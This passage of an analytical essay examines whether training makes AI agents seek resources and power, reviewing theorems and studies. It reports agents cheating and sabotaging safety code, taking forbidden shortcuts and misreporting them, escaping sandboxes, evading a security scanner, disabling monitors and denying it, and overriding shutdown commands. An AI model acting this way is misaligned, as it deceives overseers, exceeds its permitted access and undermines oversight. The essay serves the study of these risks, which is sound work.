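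The model leaves out a lot, including reflection. One reader of the essay expects reflection to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful systems, and the essay's author has since agreed that it might be the dominant one. Agents that share a lasting memory could also pass ideas to one another, and some motives might spread that way independently of training.

### What an agent that wants reward would do

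Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes several things that "wanting reward" can mean. One agent might want the highest reward for the whole episode. Another might care only about the discounted return on its present action. A third, which the essay calls an influence-seeker, would give up reward now to keep its influence over the released system. The first two behave the same way when the only score comes at the end of the task.

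An agent that wants reward for the episode has more use for resources if it thinks the episode is long. If it receives a reward after each small piece of work, it has little time to gain power. If it treats all its work after release as one episode, taking control might be the best way to secure a high reward. Longer episodes could therefore make this kind of agent more dangerous, even if they never taught it to value resources. Redwood Research suggests that developers could use MONA, the training method based on an overseer's immediate approval, to produce agents that care only about the return on each action. Taking over in a single action would be nearly impossible for such an agent, although several actions might still combine to produce a takeover.

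It isn't clear what these agents would do once scoring stops. They might behave as if they were still in training, since they can't be sure they aren't, and developers may keep training them after release.

Developers could look for such agents with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. They put the agent in an isolated environment, truthfully offer it control of its own training, and see whether it gives itself the maximum reward. An agent that cares only about reward in this episode should accept, even if it knows the developers will then decide not to release it. But it might not believe the offer. Influence-seekers, schemers and agents with the intended goal all have reasons to decline, so declining doesn't show which of these the agent is. If the developers keep retraining until an agent declines, they may end up with one that is better at hiding its motives.

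### A forecast with six kinds of goal

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) compares a similar list of candidate goals for Agent-3, an imagined AI system that does the work of a research engineer. Only a tiny part of Agent-3's training consists of week-long tasks. Most of the tasks are much shorter, but they are varied enough that the system can work unaided for weeks.

The argument for proxy goals is that very many of them would lead to high reward in training, and that AI experiments and human development both provide examples. Kokotajlo treats goals like knowledge, power and resources as special cases because they help in many settings. An agent might develop a drive to learn things, a drive to accumulate resources, or something like boredom, since repetitive situations are often traps. It might also pick up a sillier goal, such as raising any number that looks like a score, if its early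 training included thousands of computer games. A counter in its office software could then distract it from its work.

The main argument against expecting a proxy goal is that the intended goal and the developers' written rules would also lead to high reward, so we would need some reason to expect the agent to learn a proxy instead. Kokotajlo adds that proxies such as resources are rather specific compared with all the other possible proxies, and that the biases of neural networks might work against proxies in general.

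Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated the chance that a given kind of goal would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | First colleague | Second colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
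| Proxies, including resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different situations | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Several goals weighed against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The estimates add up to more than 100% because several goals can be prominent at once. The figures for proxies cover everything from shiny counters to world power, so we can't learn much from them about resources in particular. The forecasters also disagree widely, with estimates for reward ranging from 5% to 50%, and Kokotajlo calls the group extremely uncertain. The estimates are most useful as evidence that people who take the danger seriously don't expect one simple goal.

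All three thought it likely that the agent would pursue different goals in different situations. Kokotajlo compares this to a company that maximises profit until a disaster happens nearby, then stops its other work to help. A company that weighed profit against disaster relief would instead donate steadily and plan for nearby disasters. Similarly, the laboratory's agent might obey any rule that clearly forbids a booking but gather whatever it likes when the rules are vague. It would pass a permission test with clear rules, but the developers would not learn how it behaves when the rules are vague.

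### Why many goals favour having more options

The power-seeking theorems address how many other long-term goals would make resources worth having for an agent. They describe what an agent would do if it pursued its goal perfectly.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. Behind the left door it can go on to any one of three end states and stay there for good. Behind the right door there is only one. The agent's reward for each end state is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, and it will be there so long that the reward it gets on the way doesn't matter. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so

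P(max(r₁, r₂, r₃) > r₄) = 3/4

and the left door is better three times in four. The agent doesn't have to care about keeping its options open. It only has to want the best end state, which is more likely to be behind the door that leads to more of them.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general result that doesn't depend on random draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest reward is behind the left door. The theorem covers environments in which one set of long-run possibilities contains a relabelled copy of another. For agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, the larger set is best under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the smaller one.

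The group defined the power of a state as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the highest return the agent can get from that state, R(s) is the reward for being there now, and E is an average over possible reward functions. The factor in front converts a long-run total into an average per step. If rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a state that leads only to one end state has a power of 0.5. A state that leads to any of three has a power of 0.75, the average value of the best of three draws. (That this equals the probability above is a coincidence of the uniform distribution.)

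The agent's choice depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. If γ is 0, it counts only the reward in the next state, so it compares the rewards just behind the two doors and is equally likely to choose either. It becomes more likely to choose the door leading to the three end states only if it gives later rewards enough weight.

The same reasoning applies to being switched off. In Pac-Man, a player who meets a ghost is stuck in one "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. An agent that maximises average reward should therefore stay alive under most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, although few of those ways resemble the real scoring.

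These results apply to perfect agents in environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. They support the idea that very different long-term goals can make the same options useful. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also note that designers try to specify good reward functions rather than choosing them at random.

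### Goals that fit the training record

Training narrows the set of possible goals, which might remove the tendency to seek power. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) studied the goals that remain. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour was the best possible in every situation it met in training. For the CoinRun agent, the set includes reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

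The agent then enters a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on to other states. Suppose that it can reach n of these states and keep returning to each one, and that it gives later rewards enough weight for this to count. The theorem says that at least

n / (n + 1)

of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With three such states the share is at least 75%, and with 99 it is at least 99%.

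The proof works by swapping rewards. If shutting down is best under some goal, that goal must give the shutdown state a higher reward than any of the n others. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of the others lets the agent collect the high reward there repeatedly, so shutting down is no longer best. Neither state appeared in training, so the altered goal fits the training record exactly as well as the original. There are n such swaps, and each produces a different goal, so for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, there are at least n that don't.

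The theorem assumes that the agent learns a goal and that training picks it at random from the compatible set. It also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and actions, that rewards are never negative, that the agent gives enough weight to the future, and that it can't get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Krakovna and Kramar call these simplifying assumptions and hope that others will relax them.

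The random choice is the hardest assumption to accept. Swapping rewards between new states assumes that what the agent learned in training does not help predict what it will value elsewhere. But networks carry preferences from old situations to new ones, which is how the CoinRun agent came to run past the coin. If the laboratory's agent has accepted hundreds of instructions to stop a job, a goal that makes it accept the next one and a goal that makes it resist may both fit that record, but the theorem does not show that training is equally likely to produce them.

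### From useful to worth any cost

Tarsney tried to make the general idea precise without relying on a particular kind of environment. He compares options by the lotteries they make available, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that a second does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might if extra money helped with everything, the agent is almost certain to choose the first option.

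Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the others should take the first option, because the second leaves a 1/6 chance of the outcome it hates. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent to the rest should take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. So we can't say which option gives an agent more power until we know something about what it wants.

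Tarsney thinks the theory is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. It is less predictive in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people can't hope to gain that much.

An invented example shows how much depends on those risks. Suppose an agent values complete success at its goal at 1 and complete failure at 0. It can expect 0.5 if it behaves itself and 0.9 if it seizes control, but it gets nothing if somebody stops it. If p is the chance of being stopped, it should try when

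0.9 (1 − p) > 0.5

which means whenever p is below about 44%. If it could already expect 0.85 by behaving itself, it should try only when p is below about 6%. And if it also cared about people's consent, so that seizing control took 0.5 off the value of success, it should never try, because success would then be worth only 0.4. In all three cases the agent finds power useful.

Thorstad points to this gap between finding power useful and pursuing it even when the result would be catastrophic. In the theorems, power is an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and an agent might want that ability to save the whales. An agent can also have more power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings by speaking up, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But he thinks that when agents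 want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power must at least partly reduce another's.

Thorstad's sharpest objection to the theorem of Turner and colleagues is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then deal with the danger by telling agents about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. The obvious reply is that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike because they are much the same, but then we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states.

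The same problem affects the two doors. If the three end states behind the left door are so similar that the agent always values them equally, they count as one state, and the chance that the left door is better falls from 3/4 to 1/2. For the theorems to apply, there must be many things the agent could do with power, the agent must value those things differently, and training must not have made it dislike the means of getting them.

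Thorstad also doubts that we can learn which values an agent could easily have had by rearranging the ones it has. The values of someone who wants to help an old lady across the street could be swapped mathematically so that they want to rob her, but that doesn't mean they were lucky to turn out kind. Adding blackmail and murder to their options wouldn't make them any more likely to turn out a criminal. This is a good objection to treating all rearrangements as equally likely. It is less reassuring about goals that training has not tested, since an agent may have learned to handle ordinary bookings without learning anything about how much control over people is too much.

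### Counting the possible goals

A related argument is based on counting possible goals. Almost any long-term goal would give an agent a reason to scheme, meaning to do well in training so that it can pursue the goal later, whereas few goals would make it do what its developers want for its own sake. In his report on scheming, Carlsmith says this gives schemers a substantial probability, although he calls the argument "not especially principled".

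Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of different functions that get all 992 right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all of these give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. If training picked one at random, the network would fail outside its training set, but networks trained on this task do learn to add. Other researchers have deliberately made networks that score almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on new data. These bad solutions lie close to the good ones that ordinary training finds, so training must be avoiding them.

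Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we know of no reason to favour any. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a paradox about an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. The probability that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint along a random radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint anywhere in the circle. Picking a random goal is at least as vague an instruction as picking a random chord.

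The best reply to the parody is that it should count settings of a network's weights, because those are what training adjusts. Many more settings usually produce a simple function than a complicated one. In a tiny network with 20 adjustable bits, for example, a general rule for addition might use 8 bits and leave 12 free, so 4,096 settings would produce it. A table of memorised answers might use 18 and leave 2 free, so only 4 settings would produce it. A random setting would be more likely to produce a table than a general rule only if there were more than a thousand such tables for every general rule. This way of counting favours networks that generalise, as real networks do.

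One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that the corrected count still points towards schemers. Specifying helpfulness as the goal takes extra bits. Training doesn't determine those bits if an agent would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, because doing so is the best way to survive and pursue that goal. If helpfulness takes 10 bits, only one of their 1,024 possible settings makes the goal helpfulness.

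But this assumes an agent that already understands its training and can plan around it. The counting argument has predicted the behaviour of simpler agents badly. Another commenter mentions CoinRun, where moving the coin in a few training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. An astronomical number of odd rules would also have fitted those levels, but the agent didn't learn any of them. Defenders of the counting argument accept this but say a CoinRun agent is far too simple to scheme. So the argument is strongest when an agent can already scheme, and it can't show that training will produce such an agent.

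*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a middle position, that counting gives some evidence, but weaker evidence the further it is from how developers train these systems. Most of the possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would produce one without legs, but evolution produced legs easily. Nobody yet knows how hard it is to select for AI systems that leave people in control.

Belrose and Pope go further and deny that an AI system has a goal in the sense the argument requires. They think a network learns many reactions to particular situations, which people may then describe as a goal. Even an explicit objective, in their view, may not lead to scheming. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect that searching through more plans would turn up oddities, such as cleaning the operating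 theatre for ever, rather than a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That seems too confident, because the maze network did store its target separately from its skill at reaching it, though it showed nothing like a plan to deceive anyone.

### Simplicity and speed

Counting therefore favours a goal only if the goal is simple for the network that learns it. A single desire, whether for reward or for prime numbers, can guide an agent in every situation and may take up less of the network than a hundred separate habits. This favours fitness-seekers and schemers over a patchwork of habits. Schemers have an advantage over fitness-seekers in that very many long-term goals could motivate scheming.

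It is harder to say whether getting resources is a simpler goal than the intended one. "Get whatever is on offer" doesn't refer to a user, which could make it simpler. But to do its job, an agent already has to work out what the user wants, so a goal that refers to this may add very little complexity. Developers also describe the intended goal at length in their written rules, which may make it easy for a language model to adopt. Belrose and Pope warn that we can't settle such questions by intuition. If "simple" means "short in a language that gives likely things short names", calling a goal simple only repeats that it is likely. We would have to measure which goals networks learn easily.

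Selection for speed should instead favour a patchwork of habits over reward-seeking, and reward-seeking over scheming. Habits take little computation, and a model that wants reward needs less than one that wants prime numbers and must work out each time that good marks are the way to get them. The speed advantage may be small, because a schemer could rely on habits most of the time and think about its real goal only occasionally.

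Training may also turn a means into an end. Redwood Research points out that a schemer needs extra computation that makes it pursue reward only while this serves its real goal. If pursuing reward is always the best strategy in training, this computation never changes what the agent does and may disappear, leaving an agent that simply wants reward.

The same could happen with resources. An agent that gathers server time only to finish a job has to check whether the job needs it. If more server time helps in every training job, the check never changes the agent's decision, and the agent may stop checking. But if many jobs offer more hours than the agent needs, and booking the extra hours lowers its score, the agent has to keep checking, and training preserves the difference between wanting server time and wanting what it is for.

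## What language models and AI agents show

Suppose researchers trained one language model on a few short jobs and another on many long ones, scored every job correctly, and then offered both models money and access they had no use for. If the second model took more, that would be direct evidence that training on varied or long jobs can teach a model to value resources for their own sake. Further comparisons could separate the effects of variety and length.

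Experiments on language models have tended to study one part of how unintended goals arise at a time. Some trained models with rewards that the researchers knew were faulty. Others tested whether agents stop gathering things that no longer help, but did not change the agents' training. Developers' accounts of agents that misbehaved at work cover much longer tasks, but the causes were far less controlled than in the experiments.

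### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They started with a model that had only learned to predict text, and told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks whose automatic scoring the model could fool.

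The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never scored. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with users who had harmful purposes, and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked it to work on software for safety research, it tried to sabotage the software 12% of the time.

Safety training on chat-style conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better. This is a rare result about the breadth of a language model's training, and it fits the maze experiments, where variety helped if it included situations in which the unwanted behaviour reduced the agent's reward.

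Saying in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in these tasks also reduced the model's other misbehaviour, by 75 to 90%, though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. It earned reward for the same actions but learned something different from them. A likely reason is that, in human writing, people who cheat often do other bad things too. Rewarding cheating may therefore strengthen a general disregard for what people want when the cheating is forbidden, but it doesn't have to when the cheating is allowed.

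This matters for the argument about resources, because its fourth step depends on how far learning to acquire useful resources leads a system to acquire useless ones too. The Anthropic experiment is good evidence that language models can extend what they learn in training to very different behavior, and that this depends on how the model understands what it is doing. An agent that books server time at its user's request may learn different behavior from one that takes the same hours against instructions. But the researchers tested for sabotage and deceit, and didn't test whether the model would take resources it couldn't use.

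The experiment involves reward misspecification as well as goal misgeneralisation, because the scoring gave high marks to cheating. No reward function had ever scored the sabotage, however, so the faulty reward can explain the sabotage only together with the way the network generalised. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists goal misgeneralisation among the terms that are synonymous with reward hacking or closely related to it. Treating the two as the same hides a practical difference. Correcting the scores would have prevented the cheating in this experiment, but it would not have stopped the delivery robot from heading for lit windows.

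### Rewards from users who want bad advice

Other groups can't easily repeat the Anthropic study because it used a private model and gave limited details of its training. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) raised this objection in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* and instead trained 11 small, publicly available models, which had from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights.

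Each model answered messages from simulated users, and its reward was another language model's prediction of how satisfied the user would be. Half of the users would approve of harmful or flattering answers. One of them was a 23-year-old aspiring model who wanted encouragement to take up smoking to stay thin. The other half wanted sensible advice. The researchers then measured how much more harm a trained model did to the first group than to the second.

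They used three settings, and the effect of model size reversed between them. Larger models did less of this selective harm when acting as a life coach (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm), but more when giving advice as a general assistant (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72). Further tests traced the reversal to details such as the role the prompt gave the model and whether the prompt described the user's weaknesses outright. In the advice and political settings, the model had to infer from the writing style which users would welcome a bad answer, and larger models may be better at that.

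Models could earn high rewards from the faulty scoring without doing harm. The larger models acting as life coaches did this by pleasing vulnerable users with a warm tone or a personal touch, without encouraging them. What a model learned therefore depended on which answers it was already inclined to try. Eshuijs and colleagues think this protects models that learn only from their own answers, since training can't strengthen a harmful answer that the model never gives.

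The same study tested whether older safety benchmarks could have predicted the results. One of them, MACHIAVELLI (2023), consists of 134 text adventure games in which the player's choices may involve deceit, harm or the pursuit of power. Its creators built it because training an agent to maximise its score in such games might reward those choices. A model's MACHIAVELLI score had almost no correlation with the harm it learned to do in the two advice settings (0.13 and −0.05), and only a weak one in the political setting. A modest correlation would be hard to detect with 11 models, but a model's choices in a story still seem to be a poor guide to what it will learn from a faulty reward.

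### Comparing differently trained models

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examined more directly whether reinforcement learning makes language models pursue instrumental goals. It compared models trained with reinforcement learning to reason their way to correct answers, such as OpenAI's o1 series, with models trained mainly on human feedback. In one scenario, a model assigned to make money tried to copy itself. The reasoning models showed this kind of behaviour more often.

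That result fits the argument about resources, but it also has many other possible explanations. The two groups of models came from different developers and differed in size, training text and skill. Reasoning models also make more plans of every kind, including plans for staying in operation, and human feedback may have taught the other models to give answers that sound harmless. Both kinds of training use reinforcement learning, so the comparison is between two kinds of reward and doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks' variety or length.

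The scenarios may also have prompted the behaviour. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) observes that tests of this kind often cover only one family of behaviour or put models under specialised pressure. For example, a model that copies itself in a short story about making money might just be completing the story.

### Whether agents stop when a shortcut stops helping

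Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving agents ordinary office work. In one of their seven tasks, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run short. The agent can scale back some services and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another task, the agent has to submit its analyses before its virtual machine closes, and it could tamper with the controls to keep the machine running. The agent finds the shortcut, and the rules against using it, in the files and tools rather than in the prompt.

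The researchers ran ten models on every task under eight conditions, three times each, which makes 210 runs per condition. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route works | 4 |
| The same, and somebody is watching | 6 |
| The same, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| The same as the first, but success is critical | 4 |
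| Success is critical and the task has existential stakes | 3 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, and it helps | 17 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route doesn't work | 37 |

Comparing the two conditions that permit the shortcut comes closest to testing whether agents want resources as a means. Agents took the shortcut 17 times when it was useful for the job, but only once in 210 runs when the job didn't need it. An agent that valued spare credits or a longer-lived machine for their own sake would have had no reason to leave them alone in either condition, so by this measure the agents wanted very little beyond what the job required.

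One case in 210 is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the runs were independent, a true rate of about 2.6% would still be consistent with that result, and they weren't fully independent, because they shared models and tasks. The jobs were also short, and an agent might behave differently if it could keep resources for later work. Three of the seven jobs accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. The study didn't change how any model was trained, so it can't show whether broad or long training made the agents better or worse in this respect.

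Agents were most likely to take a shortcut when they could not finish the job without one, but even then they kept to the rules in more than four out of five runs. In one of these blocked tasks, the agent was 500 credits short. The model GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and said it was protecting the service, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

A review of the 86 cases supports the view that agents took shortcuts to complete their tasks. In 83 cases the shortcut served the assigned task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. In 69 it had also opened the rules, or another document that set the limits, before taking the shortcut. Some agents then described their work inaccurately, for example by calling an unauthorised transfer approved. The researchers found no coherent planning against the user's interests.

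The results also differed by model. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced none. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, the shortcut appeared in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked, but in only 4 of 18 when the prompt stated the limits of the agent's authority. Reminding the agent of the rules had the same effect, as did giving it an approved way to report that it was stuck. If the models had been pursuing a strong final goal, a way to report problems would probably not have had such a large effect.

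### A model trained for long tasks

Longer training tasks seem to have changed how some agents behave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. It often kept trying after it met a restriction in its working environment, and sometimes looked for a way round the restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

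In one case, a user told a model that OpenAI was using internally to post its results only on the company's chat system, but the task's instructions asked for them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions and posted the results on the website. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on, and disguised what it was doing when a security scanner blocked it. OpenAI paused the model's internal use, added safeguards and later restored limited access.

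This is the closest evidence from real agents about training for long tasks, but it comes from comparing products. The new model was more capable than its predecessors and presumably differed from them in other ways, so the length of its training tasks may not explain the difference in behavior. The rewards may also have been misspecified. If the automatic scoring of long tasks gave credit for finished work regardless of how the model finished it, training would have rewarded the model for continuing past a restriction.

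Length can also raise the number of incidents without changing an agent's goals at all. If each attempt at a hard step carries a chance p of crossing a line, then over k attempts the chance of crossing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, this probability is about 10% for ten attempts and about 87% for two hundred. An agent that never gives up will reach two hundred attempts. Researchers would have to compare the rate per attempt to find out whether long training had changed the agent's goals or only how long it kept trying.

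OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training this skill helped the model stay within its limits for longer. Part of the problem was therefore a lack of competence, similar to the "hot mess" study's finding that models become steadily more inconsistent over long tasks. In most of the cases OpenAI describes, the model was seeking something that would help with its task, and none clearly shows a goal that outlasted the task. In one case that is harder to explain, the model noticed during a test of OpenAI's new safeguards that a computing resource had gone missing, and it began to explore its user's other machines. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines, which OpenAI says it had no good reason to do. It may have been looking for a replacement, but this could also be a small sign of a habit of seeking access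 whether or not the task needs it.

### Agents that kept going after they had the answer

The most serious incident of 2026 involved many agents working over several days. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, its agents escaped from their isolated environments. They got into parts of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the behaviour to reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication between agents, and willingness to adopt other agents' goals.

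Reward hacking played an important part. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this behavior. The company thinks this may have made the model more inclined to do similar things in the July tests. So some of the rewards were wrong, as in Anthropic's experiment.

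Impossible tasks had a similar effect to the blocked route in the office experiment. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 test tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in the messages they left for one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

Many agents kept seeking further access long after it had stopped being useful. Most had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats. According to OpenAI, the program it actually used made no such check, so this effort did not raise their scores.

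These agents wanted the access because they falsely believed that their task required it, and they wrote that belief down. Their behavior resembles that of the maze agent that kept collecting surplus keys, but nobody could tell whether that agent wanted the keys for their own sake.

Some cases are harder to explain in this way. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue access, information and credentials that might help the group as a whole. One noted that helping another agent wouldn't benefit its own task but might produce something generally useful. Of these incidents, this comes closest to acquiring resources in general, beyond what a task requires. The agents still expected somebody in the group to use what they gathered, so they were gathering it for shared purposes rather than for its own sake. But no user had given them those purposes,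 and an overseer watching a single agent would have seen it collecting credentials that its task didn't require.

In some training tasks, OpenAI lets agents delegate work and talk to one another. The company believes that agents without these features began to communicate because they generalised from that training. If agents were correctly rewarded for cooperating in tasks that allowed it, and then carried the habit into tasks that didn't, their communication would be much closer to goal misgeneralisation than the cheating was. But it isn't a clear case, because unauthorised messages also appeared during training, where they may have helped some agents score well.

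The agents didn't all behave alike. Some read the group's messages, judged the activity unethical and took no further part, and others objected to particular tactics. The setting mattered even more. In a later test, OpenAI found that running the model with the instructions and software used for ordinary ChatGPT users could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise other systems. An agent with a fixed desire for access should have wanted it in both settings, though it might have hidden the desire better in one of them. The difference fits the forecast that agents will pursue different goals in different situations.

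### What developers can and can't infer

Later in 2026, OpenAI agents interfered with the company's monitoring while doing routine programming. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases. On 3 October, an agent repairing software switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search of the company's chat system, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. In the other case, which became known on 6 October, an agent moving a program removed its monitor to match another version of the software, then told the user that it hadn't.

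In each of these cases, the agent could point to an instruction that seemed to call for disabling the monitor, and it had considered whether to keep the safeguard. The cases still look alarming because an agent that wants power would also have an obvious motive to remove a monitor. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be an example of "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agent pushed on with its job too hard, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company hasn't decided whether the cause is excessive zeal in following instructions or a tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with the monitoring off.

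The false denial about the monitor is harder to explain as overzealousness, because it didn't help move the program. It may have been careless reporting, like the inaccurate summaries in the office experiment, or an attempt to avoid blame. A useful test would give agents the same programming job with a monitor that doesn't get in the way. An overzealous agent should leave the monitor alone, while one that tends to evade monitoring should sometimes remove it anyway.

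A rising number of such incidents isn't evidence of a single growing motive, because the incidents can have different causes. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who complains that people have grouped together incidents involving different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment, whereas Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, but 21 of its 24 cases from public sources come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. This probably reflects how much the company publishes. The catalogue's descriptions also often give too little detail to show why an agent acted as it did.

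An agent's written reasoning can help, as it did in the July incident, but only if training doesn't reward or penalize it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A researcher who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had mostly stopped taking shortcuts.

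Google also tested whether Gemini 4 Argon would sabotage safety monitoring when tempted to, and found that it didn't, although in rare cases during training the model tried to game its scoring. The lack of sabotage is evidence against a general drive to escape control in that model. It is weaker evidence about whether the model would collect spare resources, because sabotage is much more drastic and developers have trained against it directly.

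In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from its models and was unwilling to infer much from good behaviour. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. An evaluator can therefore accept that an agent is safe for now without knowing its goals.

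### Rival explanations

An agent that appears to want resources or power may only be imitating its training text. Language models learn from many stories about machines that seize control and refuse to be switched off, and a model might act out such a story without having any of its character's goals. The effect of changing the prompt in Anthropic's experiment supports a version of this explanation, because it suggests that what the model had learned from text about cheating shaped what it learned from reward. But a model that was copying a power-hungry character would presumably take spare credits whether or not they helped with a budget. The agents in the office experiment almost never took credits that didn't help, and they usually tried the approved route first.

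A model may also play a part in a test if the scenario is so dramatic that it infers somebody wants a dramatic response. Hopman and colleagues, cited by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, found little scheming in realistic scenarios but a strong effect from short passages in the prompt that encouraged the model to act independently. In the office experiment, making the stakes existential didn't increase the use of shortcuts. The researchers found only 11 clear mentions of a possible test in 1,680 transcripts, and in ten of those the agent didn't take the shortcut. A model might suspect a test without writing it down, so the low count doesn't rule out that some agents were playing a part.

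Role-play is hard to rule out as an explanation for the July incident, even though the damage was real. The agents knew they were taking a test that asked them to break into software, so they may have treated every system they met as part of the exercise. But some of them recognised that they were attacking a real company and carried on. The October cases arose in everyday programming work, where nothing suggested a story about a rogue machine.

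Overeagerness to complete the assigned task explains much of the remaining evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on scheming, discusses an experiment in which models played chess against a very strong program. The models occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially after the researchers told them that they couldn't win by normal play, which is easy to read as a hint to cheat. The review also describes models that sometimes overrode a command to shut down midway through a series of maths problems, even when explicitly told not to. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues summarise later analysis that attributes much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions. A model told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown may give more weight to the first instruction.

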